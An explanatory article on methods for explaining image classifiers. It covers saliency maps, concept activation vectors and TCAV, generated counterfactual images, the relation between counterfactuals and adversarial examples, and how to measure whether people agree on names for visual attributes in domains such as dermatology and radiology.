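# Explaining image classifiers with concepts and generated images, and where such explanations stop working

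## What a concept or a generated image explains

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat and dog, healthy and diseased retina, or two hundred bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A trained network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and you can't tell from reading them why it classified a particular picture as a cat. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain the output through visual attributes, which are properties that can vary between images, such as the size of the pupils or the brightness of a spot. Some of these methods score a list of attributes. Others use a generative model, a network that produces images, to redraw the picture with one attribute changed.

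Such explanations are easiest to produce and judge for faces and animals, because almost everyone has words for what they see. But a classifier of retinal photographs, X-rays or microscope images of cells may rely on an attribute that only specialists know, or that nobody has named.

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, starting with the pixel values, and computes new numbers from them. The numbers at an intermediate layer are the image's activations at that layer. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit, and a standard formula converts the logits *h* into probabilities:

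p(class k) = exp(h_k) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 6 in favour of "cat" gives a probability of 99.8%, and a gap of 4 still gives 98.2%, so an edit that reduces the gap from 6 to 4 barely changes the probability. The same edit on a picture with a gap of 2 lowers the probability from 88% to 50%. This is a good reason to measure the effect of an edit in logits, as many explanation methods do.

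### What a saliency map leaves out

The most common visual explanation is the saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a prediction. The basic version computes the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, ∂h_k(x)/∂x_{a,b}, and colours pixels with large derivatives brightly.

If a heatmap for a cat photograph highlights the eyes, the classifier may be responding to the size of the pupils, their slit shape, the colour of the iris or the glint on the cornea, and the map could look the same in each case. Similarly, *TextCAM* (2025) points out that a highlighted beak does not show whether shape, colour or texture mattered, and *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes heatmaps that point to a bird's head or upper body whatever the species. Overall contrast or lighting is even harder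 to show on a map, because it belongs to the whole picture and not to any one region. *Explaining in Style* (2021) also objects that heatmaps in general, even when they mark the right region, do not show how that region would have to change for the output to change.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 participants with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture, after looking at twelve similar pictures and the network's results on them. Participants who also saw saliency maps for the twelve pictures predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). The gain is small and the evidence for it is weak. Across all conditions, people did worse than chance on pictures that the network got wrong. The maps did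 change what people looked for. With maps, 83.9% of the features that participants mentioned were ones that a map can mark, such as legs and outlines. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and participants mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps can draw attention away from contrast or lighting when these are the real cause, though their data are inconclusive.

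Saliency maps did no better in an earlier experiment that suited them better. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network had relied on the caption or the object. A caption occupies its own strip of the image, so location should have been enough to show which mattered more. Yet fifty online workers who studied the saliency maps identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

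Both experiments used networks that are now old, but the basic complaint persists. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, still lists the lack of a conceptual level among the limits of saliency maps. Good maps also remain difficult to get with bigger networks, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports.

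### Two ways to explain a cat/dog classifier

A concept is an attribute or object part that serves as a unit of explanation. If a classifier tells cats from dogs partly by the size of the pupils, a concept method would explain it with a score for "large pupils". The method needs some representation of the concept, which may be a label, a set of example images or a direction in activation space. In rough outline, an analyst using example images collects pictures of animals with and without large pupils and feeds both sets to the classifier. The analyst then finds the direction in which the activations of the two sets differ, and computes the score by measuring whether a small step in that direction raises or lowers the "cat" logit.

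Such a number can add a lot of information to a map. In one case from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A reader could not have learned from a heatmap over the animal's flank that spots were the problem.

A generative method shows the attribute and leaves the viewer to name it. It redraws the same cat with larger pupils, runs the classifier on the new picture and reports the change in output, such as a ten-point drop in the probability of "cat". The redrawn picture is a counterfactual image, which is an image edited to show what change would alter the classifier's output. The edit has to leave the rest of the cat unchanged so that the drop can be attributed to the pupils. A photograph of a dog would also alter the output, but it differs from the cat in too many ways to show which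 difference mattered.

Three kinds of model do most of the work in these methods.

- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures. The generator's internal numbers form its latent space. A latent direction is a way of changing them that changes the image consistently, so that a step along it might enlarge the pupils of any cat the generator draws.
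- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it produces a picture by many small rounds of denoising. To edit an existing photograph, a method can add some noise to it and steer the denoising towards the change it wants.
- A vision-language model, such as CLIP, learns from large numbers of images paired with text. It can score how well the phrase "a cat with large pupils" fits a picture, and some models of this kind can also write a description. Explanation methods use it to attach words to what they find.

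A concept score can only be as good as the concept it measures, and an analyst who never thought of pupils will get no score for them unless the method itself searches the activations for concepts. A counterfactual image can reveal an attribute that nobody had thought of, but a viewer may miss the change or misidentify it.

### Three questions to keep apart

An explanation that mentions pupils invites three separate questions:

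- Does the classifier respond to the attribute?
- Can the intended reader recognise it?
- Does it have a connection with the label in the world?

The cat/dog classifier shows that an attribute can strongly affect a classifier and be easy to recognise without being properly connected to the label. Suppose most of the cat pictures were taken outdoors at noon and most of the dog pictures indoors in the evening, so that the cats have narrow pupils and the dogs wide ones. A classifier trained on these pictures can respond strongly to pupil size, which any reader can recognise, but pupil size mostly depends on how bright the light was. The area of a domestic cat's pupil changes about 135-fold with the light. An attribute that predicts the label in the data without a proper connection to it is a shortcut. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, say their method "explains a classifier,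 not reality". Exposing shortcuts is one of the main uses of these methods, so an explanation can be good even when the attribute it identifies has a poor connection with the world.

Pupil shape visibly differs between cats and dogs. Domestic dogs have round pupils, as *Morphology and Histology of the Orbital Region and Eye* records, while a cat's pupil narrows to a vertical slit. But a classifier that tells the two apart by their ears may not respond to pupil shape at all, and editing the eyes would then leave its logits unchanged. It is easy to assume that the classifier uses pupil shape, because an explanation that agrees with what the reader already knows about cats looks right before anyone has run the classifier. A viewer may also name the wrong attribute. A cat's pupil becomes rounder as it opens, so a picture with larger pupils also has rounder ones, and a viewer who reports "size"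 may have missed that the classifier responds to shape.

In a third situation, the classifier responds to a real difference that the reader cannot see, such as a very fine regularity in the texture of the fur. How much an explanation tells readers also depends on what they already know. Lang and Mosseri report that their method, applied to a classifier of retinal photographs, brought out hard exudates, a well-known marker of diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina. An eye specialist would recognise the marker, but most other people would see pale specks and could not tell whether they were a symptom or dust on the lens.

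Each question needs different evidence. Running the classifier again on edited images tests the response. Testing recognition requires asking the people the explanation is meant for. Checking the connection with the label requires knowledge from outside the classifier, such as anatomy, clinical findings or photographs taken under other conditions. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) draw part of this distinction in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They separate fidelity (whether the explanation describes what the model does) from understandability, but neither term covers whether the model is right to do it.

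An explanation method can fail to expose a signal that a classifier relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial signals in training images and obtained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested saliency-type maps, concept scores and a ranking of influential training images. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially when it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. The maps also tended to indicate reliance on a planted signal in models that did not use it.

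### Why an adversarial example explains nothing

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, or none that is meaningful to them, yet the classifier changes its answer, often with high confidence. For example, adding a certain pattern of faint noise can change the answer from "cat" to "dog". This edit is even smaller than a change of pupils, but it shows the reader only that the output can change.

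The awkward part is that counterfactual explanations come from the same computation. Given an image x that the classifier f assigns to class y, both look for the closest image x′ that f assigns to some other class y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y

where d is a measure of distance. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, already noted the kinship. Applied to a loan application, the computation yields something useful, for example that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Applied to pixels, it tends to yield noise.

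The 2017 paper attributed the difference to the unsuitable distance measures used by adversarial methods, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and to the resulting images falling outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both explanations in *Semantics and explanation* (2020). Other researchers had changed a classifier's output by altering a single pixel, a concentrated and visible change that still explained nothing. Adversarial images also keep working after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in whether the changed feature means something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and the redness of one pixel does not.

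Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, prefers a distinction that does not depend on the audience. An adversarial example must be misclassified relative to the true label, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier that read handwritten digits perfectly would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but nobody could construct an adversarial example for it. This definition is clear, but it does not separate informative edits from uninformative ones. If a cat is redrawn with larger pupils until the output becomes "dog", the animal is still a cat and the classifier is now wrong. A small enough edit of this kind counts as adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, but it still shows the reader what the classifier responds to. Browne and Swift's criterion is better for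 explanation, though they were too pessimistic in thinking that image classifiers would stay unexplained until someone deciphered their hidden layers. A generative model offers another way to explain them, because it can change an image in terms of features that people see.

Some adversarial patterns seem to be connected with the label, and others don't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that standard datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans, and they attributed adversarial examples to these patterns. As with the fur texture, the network responds to these patterns and they are connected with the label, but people don't recognize them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that other adversarial examples use no such pattern and instead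 exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the interference that arises when a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still treats their origin as an open question. On any of these accounts, a person can't learn anything about cats or dogs from the noise.

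Bender and colleagues argue that even a realistic edit from a good generative model is not always safe to read as an explanation. A classifier's output varies erratically over short distances even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest realistic edit can settle on one of these local quirks. For example, a faint combination of unrelated pixel changes may be enough to change how a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious" is classified, but a decisive change to the mouth alone would be more informative. Bender and colleagues prefer a poor image that clearly shows which features the classifier uses to a beautiful one that does not.

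### The order of the work

The first question in producing or judging an explanation of this kind is whether the domain's attributes can be described in words that the intended readers share. If they can, the direct approach is to score concepts named in advance, for example with concept activation vectors, which are directions in activation space that separate images showing a concept from images that do not. If the list of concepts is missing or doubtful, a method can search the activations for candidates to be named afterwards. A generative model can also show the attributes in images. *Explaining in Style* presents StylEx, which trains a GAN to show them one at a time, and newer methods use diffusion and flow models. Computational checks must then establish that the edits to the images reflect the classifier and not artifacts of the generator. In medicine and microscopy, specialists then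 have to interpret what the images show. If even they have no word for an attribute, the remaining test is whether people who have seen a few examples can pick out another.

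## Deciding whether the domain's attributes can be put into words

Before choosing a method, an analyst should ask four questions about each attribute that the classifier might be using:

1. Can people see the attribute in the image?
2. Do the intended readers have a word for it?
3. Do they apply that word to the same images?
4. Does a labelled dataset or a vision-language model cover it?

Agreement on attributes can vary widely within one domain. People agree almost perfectly on who wears glasses but hardly at all on who has high cheekbones. At this stage nobody knows which attributes the classifier uses, so the candidates have to come from specialists' checklists, existing dataset labels and looking through pictures of each class. If a generative method later reveals an unlisted attribute, it has to be assessed in the same way.

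Whether people can see an attribute depends partly on the display. Many satellites record infrared light, which people can see only after software converts it to a visible colour. A network can also pick up a slight difference in average brightness between two classes that no one would notice in a pair of pictures. An analyst can test whether an attribute is visible by showing readers pairs of images, only some of which differ in the attribute, and asking which pairs differ.

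Whether an attribute can be put into words depends on who will read the explanation. Specialists often have words that other people lack, and sometimes they have too many words for the same thing. Dermatologists, for example, examine moles with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing terminologies for what the dermatoscope shows, one metaphoric and one descriptive.

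### Measuring name agreement

Psychologists use a measure called name agreement to check whether people call the same picture by the same name when they prepare pictures for experiments on memory and language. An analyst can adapt it to attributes. The analyst shows each viewer a few pairs of pictures that differ only in the attribute, asks for the difference in a few words, and counts how many viewers give the same answer. *Explaining in Style* included a test of this kind, but only for faces and for cats and dogs, where lay viewers were likely to choose similar words.

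The usual statistic is the entropy of the answers,

H = Σ_i p_i log2(1/p_i)

where p_i is the share of viewers who gave name i. If all ten viewers say "glasses", the only share is 1, and since log2(1) = 0, H is 0 bits. If four viewers say "wrinkles", three "tired" and three "older", then

H = 0.4 × log2(1/0.4) + 2 × 0.3 × log2(1/0.3) ≈ 0.53 + 1.04 = 1.57 bits

Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally popular names, here almost exactly three. Ten viewers give only a rough estimate of H, because one viewer who disagrees with the rest raises it from 0 to 0.47.

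Perfect agreement is too strict a standard even for household objects. In *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement*, Lefebvre, Turcotte and colleagues (2026) asked 211 French speakers to name 237 photographs of common objects and found a mean H of 0.67 in Quebec and 0.73 in France. *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English* reports a mean of 1.38, and the other photographic collections it compares range from 0.69 to 1.86. So an attribute with an H of 1.57 is no harder to name than the average object in some of these collections. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) reports that names in Mandarin also vary by subject, least for animals and plants and more for people, clothing and buildings. All these norms are for objects, and the wording for attributes may well vary more.

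Viewers need a way to say that they have no answer. *North-American Norms for Name Disagreement* (O'Sullivan, Lepage and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes "don't know object" from "don't know name". For attributes, the corresponding answers would be "I see no difference" and "I see it but have no word for it", which bear directly on the first two questions of the check. The formula for H leaves such answers out, so if seven of ten viewers have no word and the other three happen to agree, H is 0. The share of "don't know" answers should therefore always be reported with H.

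The analyst must also decide which answers count as the same name, preferably before seeing them. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' naming data, only 51% of people called a picture simply "chair", but the rest gave answers containing the word, such as "desk chair" and "swivel chair". The Dutch norms in *Bank of Standardized Stimuli (BOSS)* merge spellings and plurals and ignore adjectives that don't define a type of object, so "blue cup" counts as "cup". Ignoring such adjectives would erase distinctions between attributes, because "larger pupils" and "rounder pupils" differ only in the adjective.

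A high H can mean that the attribute is incoherent. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of a control that dilates the pupils in some pictures and shortens the ears in others, so viewers of different pictures would give different but correct answers. A coherent attribute, such as a slight blurring of the border between two tissues, may also have a high H because there is no common word for it. Other causes are synonyms and misidentification. British speakers divide between "sofa", "settee" and "couch", which the analyst can merge. Some people who saw a drawing of asparagus took it for a twig, and merging answers can't correct that mistake.

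To tell these cases apart, the analyst can show each viewer several sets of pictures for the same attribute. If a viewer's own answer changes from set to set, the attribute is probably incoherent. If each viewer's answer stays the same but differs from other viewers' answers, they are probably seeing the same thing without a shared name for it. In a more direct test, viewers pick out another example of the attribute without naming anything. The analyst also needs to read the answers when H is low, because ten viewers who all write "eyes" produce 0 bits without saying what about the eyes changed.

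### Measuring whether people apply a word consistently

H measures whether people come up with the same word, but people who do may still apply it to different images. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently judged 1,000 celebrity photographs. They disagreed about pointy noses in 490 photographs, high cheekbones in 512 and oval faces in 466, roughly what coin tosses would give. They disagreed about eyeglasses in only three, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

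Such percentages flatter rare attributes. If 3% of faces are bald, two annotators who assign the label at random to 3% of the pictures will agree on 94% of them, nearly always because both answered "not bald". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators.

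Observers can show similar percentage agreement on two terms even when one term is much less reliable than the other. In *Interobserver variability in high-resolution CT of the lungs*, two observers read 126 scans and agreed on 94% of them about one type of small nodule. They marked this type in only 6.5 scans on average, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, and kappa is (0.944 − 0.900) / (1 − 0.900) = 0.44. The counts imply that both observers found the nodules in the same scan only three times. For a more common type, called tree-in-bud, they agreed on 97% of scans and kappa was 0.85.

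Many medical papers translate kappa into words using the bands of Landis and Koch, which *Interobserver Agreement for Single Operator Choledochoscopy Imaging* lists: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Kentley and colleagues call everything below 0.4 poor, so a kappa of 0.35 can be "fair" or "poor", and the number is more useful than the adjective. Kappa also depends on how common the finding is, so it is best to publish raw agreement alongside it. In *A Novel Reading Scheme for Assessing the Extent of Radiographic Abnormalities*, the kappa for one type of shadow on chest X-rays rose from 0.421 to 0.720 after adjustment for prevalence and for the readers' different tendencies to report it.

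### Published agreement on clinical descriptors

Kappas for standard clinical descriptors cover most of the scale, often within a single study. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues compared five dermatologists on 22 measures in 200 images of skin lesions (*Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, 2022). Most kappas fell between 0.3 and 0.5. The highest was 0.55, for shiny white streaks, and the lowest was 0.05, for structureless brown areas.

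In radiology, the highest levels of agreement are better and the lowest are similar. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists read 60 chest X-rays. Their agreement was 0.82 on fibrosis and 0.79 on cavities, but 0.48 on opacity and 0.31 on consolidation, where air spaces in the lung have filled with fluid or other material. Because there were so few images, the 95% interval for consolidation is wide, from 0.08 to 0.54. On the lung CT scans above, kappas for individual patterns ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. Breast ultrasound has an official vocabulary, BI-RADS, but *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found agreement of only 0.33 on the margin of a mass, compared with 0.66 on its orientation. Among nine observers of bile-duct endoscopy videos, the highest agreement on any descriptor was 0.14.

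Agreement can be low even when an attribute is considered well defined. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues regard blue-black pigmentation as well defined, but its kappa was 0.18. Experience helps somewhat. *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, a study of a newer skin-imaging technique, reports agreement of 0.77 among experienced readers and 0.63 among novices on the marker "lobules". Agreement can also vary with the patient population. For cavities on children's chest X-rays, *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* reports 0.53 where tuberculosis is rare and 0.00 where it is common, using intraclass correlation, a related measure of agreement. An analyst therefore can't assume that a published figure applies to other readers and other images.

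One remedy for poor agreement is to use broader terms. Kentley and colleagues started with 31 fine-grained features, and 20 dermoscopy experts agreed poorly or moderately on most of them. They merged the features into nine groups and kept the six that were usable. The experts' median kappa for these ranged from 0.30 for dots to 0.77 for blood vessels. App users from outside dermatology, many of them medical students, reached 0.39 to 0.80 after a tutorial and a screening test. But merging loses information, because the term "dots" covers both regular and irregular dots, and a classifier could be responding to that distinction.

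### What datasets and vision-language models cover

A dataset may label an attribute badly even when people can label it consistently. In a study by Wu, Bezold and colleagues, two annotators disagreed about goatees in only 16 of 1,000 photographs. But when the researchers audited 500 photographs labelled as showing a goatee in CelebA, the standard dataset of face attributes, they judged 57% of the labels wrong. Short facial hair is ambiguous, and nobody outside the labelling company knows what definition its staff used.

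In CUB, the standard dataset of bird photographs, the problem is instead unreliable labels. The dataset lists 312 attributes for 11,788 pictures of 200 species, and each picture's labels come from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) notes that some workers called a belly red where others chose rufous, a reddish brown. It therefore took a majority vote within each species, which gives every bird of a species the same labels, even if the sexes differ or the legs are out of sight. It also removed rare attributes, leaving 112, and much later work uses this version. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the original labels for each picture and found that they match in only about 82% of cases. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as definite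 raised the figure to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the mismatch.

A vision-language model can replace missing labels if its scores follow the attribute, but having the phrase in its vocabulary is not enough. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients, extracting 376,194 phrases from the reports. They tested how well it recognised findings from a text prompt alone, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a scan with the finding scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The model's average ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 across four sets of patients, which was better than the five models they compared it with but hardly good enough to replace labels. It did well on consolidation, reaching 0.86 in one set, and its scores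 for consolidation rose with the size of the affected area (a correlation of 0.58). For lung nodules the correlation was 0.17. An analyst can do a first check of this kind with a few hundred labelled images from their own domain.

### Nine domains compared

The table gives typical answers for nine domains. "Measure first" means an analyst should test agreement on a sample with the intended readers before relying on the words.

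| Domain | Visible? | A word for it? | Applied consistently? | Dataset or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly | Yes, everyday words | From near-perfect (eyeglasses) to chance level (high cheekbones) | CelebA has 40 attributes, some with many wrong labels |
| Birds | Mostly, but pose can hide parts | Yes, with finer terms for experts | Uneven, especially for similar colours | CUB has 312 attributes; species-level labels match about 82% of picture-level ones |
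| Plant disease | Spots and discolouration, yes | Yes, for common symptoms | Measure first | Labels usually give the disease, not its appearance |
| Dermatology | Usually, with a dermatoscope | Specialists, in two terminologies | Kappa 0.05 to 0.55 | Few reliable attribute labels; specialised models exist |
| Radiology | Many findings, but not every signal | Specialists | Kappa 0.31 to 0.82 (chest X-ray), 0.28 to 0.85 (lung CT) | Plenty of text in reports; models score modestly |
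| Pathology | Usually, at the right magnification | Specialists | Varies between observers; measure first | Costly concept labels; specialised models exist |
| Retinal photographs | Lesions yes, some signals no | Specialists, for known lesions | Measure first | Disease labels are easier to find than lesion labels |
| Cell microscopy | Depends on stain and magnification | For cell parts yes, for subtle textures often not | Measure first | Labels often record the treatment or cell type |
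| Satellite images | Yes in visible light, infrared only after conversion | Yes for roads and roofs, specialist terms for vegetation | Measure first | Land-use labels are common, labels for finer attributes less so |

Pathology has an established vocabulary, but it can still be hard to use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that any pathologist recognises, such as necrosis (dead tissue) and mitotic figures (dividing cells). According to the paper, concept methods remain underused in the field partly because labels for these concepts are expensive and vary between observers.

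### Why specialist vocabularies do not settle the matter

This check may matter less for known medical findings, because medicine has spent decades standardising its terms. An eye specialist, for example, could have listed hard exudates in advance. *Explaining in Style* also reports that the top attributes of its leaf disease classifier matched known disease indicators.

But specialists built their vocabularies to describe what they were looking for, and a classifier can use other features. Classifiers can predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph, which eye specialists cannot do by looking. Wu, Witschey and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. A checklist of findings was not designed to capture the features that carry this information, so a method that scores only the listed terms may attribute the effect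 of those features to a term that correlates with them.

A larger vocabulary does not remove this danger. Wu, Witschey and colleagues used their 376,194 phrases to examine simple classifiers for 221 diagnoses and other conditions in patients' records. One phrase, about calcium deposits in the aorta and the coronary arteries, ranked first for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. The phrase was accurate radiology but described these conditions poorly, and it probably served as a sign of age or general ill health. For 86 conditions, though, the researchers restricted the phrases to evidence that clinicians had specified, and accuracy did not fall (a mean AUROC of 0.751, against 0.741 before). Suitable words therefore existed for those conditions, but the unrestricted classifiers had not favoured them. Specialist terms are thus a good starting point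 if the analyst also uses a method that can find attributes outside the list.

### Which methods the answers favour

If all four answers are yes, scoring concepts named in advance is the simplest choice, and readers can check the result in their own words. If only the dataset is missing, specialists can pick example images for a concept activation vector. A vision-language model can also score the images, once someone has confirmed on a labelled sample that its scores follow the attribute.

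A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then computes the class from them. It is less suitable when people apply the word for a concept inconsistently, because such a word makes a poor training label. The analyst can switch to a broader term, which loses detail as described above, or define the concept using only images on which several readers agree.

When people can see an attribute but not name it, a generative method that changes one attribute at a time, followed by a matching test, is the better choice. Searching the classifier's activations can also find such attributes, but the automatic naming that often follows can mislabel them.

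If nobody can see an attribute, a generator may be able to exaggerate it until it becomes visible, or the analyst can measure it directly, for example as mean brightness or vessel width, and report a number. If neither works, it is better to report that the classifier responds to an unidentified attribute than to give that attribute the nearest familiar name.

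## Explaining a classifier with concepts named in advance

When the intended readers share words for what they see, an analyst can list concepts in advance and measure how each one affects the classifier. The analyst can test a finished classifier from outside, or train a new one that has to compute the class from the concepts. Both methods produce a list of familiar words with numbers beside them, which is equally easy to read whether the numbers are right or wrong.

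### Testing a finished classifier

The standard method for a finished classifier is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Kim and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the caption experiment described earlier. To find out whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the network's training data, and for one class Kim and colleagues managed with 30 pictures of each concept.
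2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped pictures.
4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra logit changes when the activations move a tiny step along v.
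5. Count the zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

If f_l(x) stands for the activations of picture x at layer l, and h_{l,k} for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class k, the rate in step 4 is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of pictures of class k with S(x) > 0. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For a picture where the gradient of the logit is (2, −1), S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards the concept raises the logit and the picture counts as positive. For a picture with the gradient (1, −1), S = −0.2 and it counts as negative.

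The choice of layer affects how well a linear classifier can separate a concept from random pictures. Kim and colleagues tested their linear classifiers on held-out pictures and found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier in later layers. If the linear classifier cannot separate new concept pictures from random ones, its vector does not represent the concept and the score is meaningless.

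### When a score of 0.8 is no evidence

Suppose an analyst tests the concept "large pupils" on 100 dog pictures, and the derivative of the "dog" logit along the concept's vector is positive for 80 of them, giving a score of 0.8. These results can't be treated like 100 separate tosses of a fair coin, which would give 80 or more heads less than once in a billion trials, because all the derivatives use the same vector. If the dog logit responds to similar directions in most dog pictures, then almost any vector will give a positive derivative for most of them or a negative one for most of them.

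The extreme case is the last layer before the logits. There the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, h = w · a + b, so its gradient is w for every picture. Unless v is perpendicular to w, the score is therefore 0 or 1, even if v comes from a meaningless set of pictures.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 because swapping two sets of random pictures reverses the vector and turns a score of s into 1 − s, so the scores of random vectors are symmetric around 0.5.

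Suppose ten reruns of the pupil test give 0.80, 0.35, 0.90, 0.15, 0.70, 0.25, 0.85, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation 0.26, so

t = (0.55 − 0.5) / (0.26 / √10) ≈ 0.6

and p is about 0.56. The first score of 0.8 was luck. If the ten scores had all fallen between 0.74 and 0.85, the evidence for an effect of this vector would be strong. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras at one layer of a network, and the test eliminated it.

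With 500 reruns and the same spread, a mean of only 0.53 would pass the test at the 5% level, even after Kim and colleagues' correction for multiple tests. An analyst should therefore report the mean and the spread, and compare them with the scores of vectors trained on two random sets. The TCAV score also does not depend on the size of the derivatives, so a concept that barely moves the logit can score 1.0. *Visual-TCAV* estimates how much a concept contributes, partly to address this problem.

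A bigger problem is that every rerun uses the same concept pictures. If the analyst took all the large-pupil pictures in dim light, every rerun will produce a vector that mixes pupil size with dimness, and the scores will be stable but misleading. One check is to sort a fresh set of pictures by how closely their activations align with the vector and look at both ends of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, so that vector reflected suits or ties.

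TCAV did well where the right answer was roughly known. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues trained four networks with captions of varying reliability. The score for the object followed the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. Both were high for cabs, and for cucumbers both rose as the captions became less reliable. But Kim and colleagues knew about the captions and tested for them. When Adebayo and colleagues planted signals that the user did not know about, concept scores did not reveal them.

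Kim and colleagues also tested a classifier that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high, and the classifier did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The scores were useful to her because she already knew which signs belong to which grade.

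### The pictures that define a concept

A concept vector depends on both the classifier and the probe set, the pictures that define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the probe set matters. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two probe sets with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). One simple method predicts the network's output from the objects present in an image. It explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks when it used ADE20k, and by playthings and roads when it used Pascal.

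The concept activation vectors differed just as much. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared each concept's vectors from the two probe sets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, although the vectors detected their concepts well within their own probe sets (mean AUROC 0.92 and 0.88). They suspect that differences in the probe sets' content are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend a probe set that resembles the classifier's training data, but concede that few labelled sets are available.

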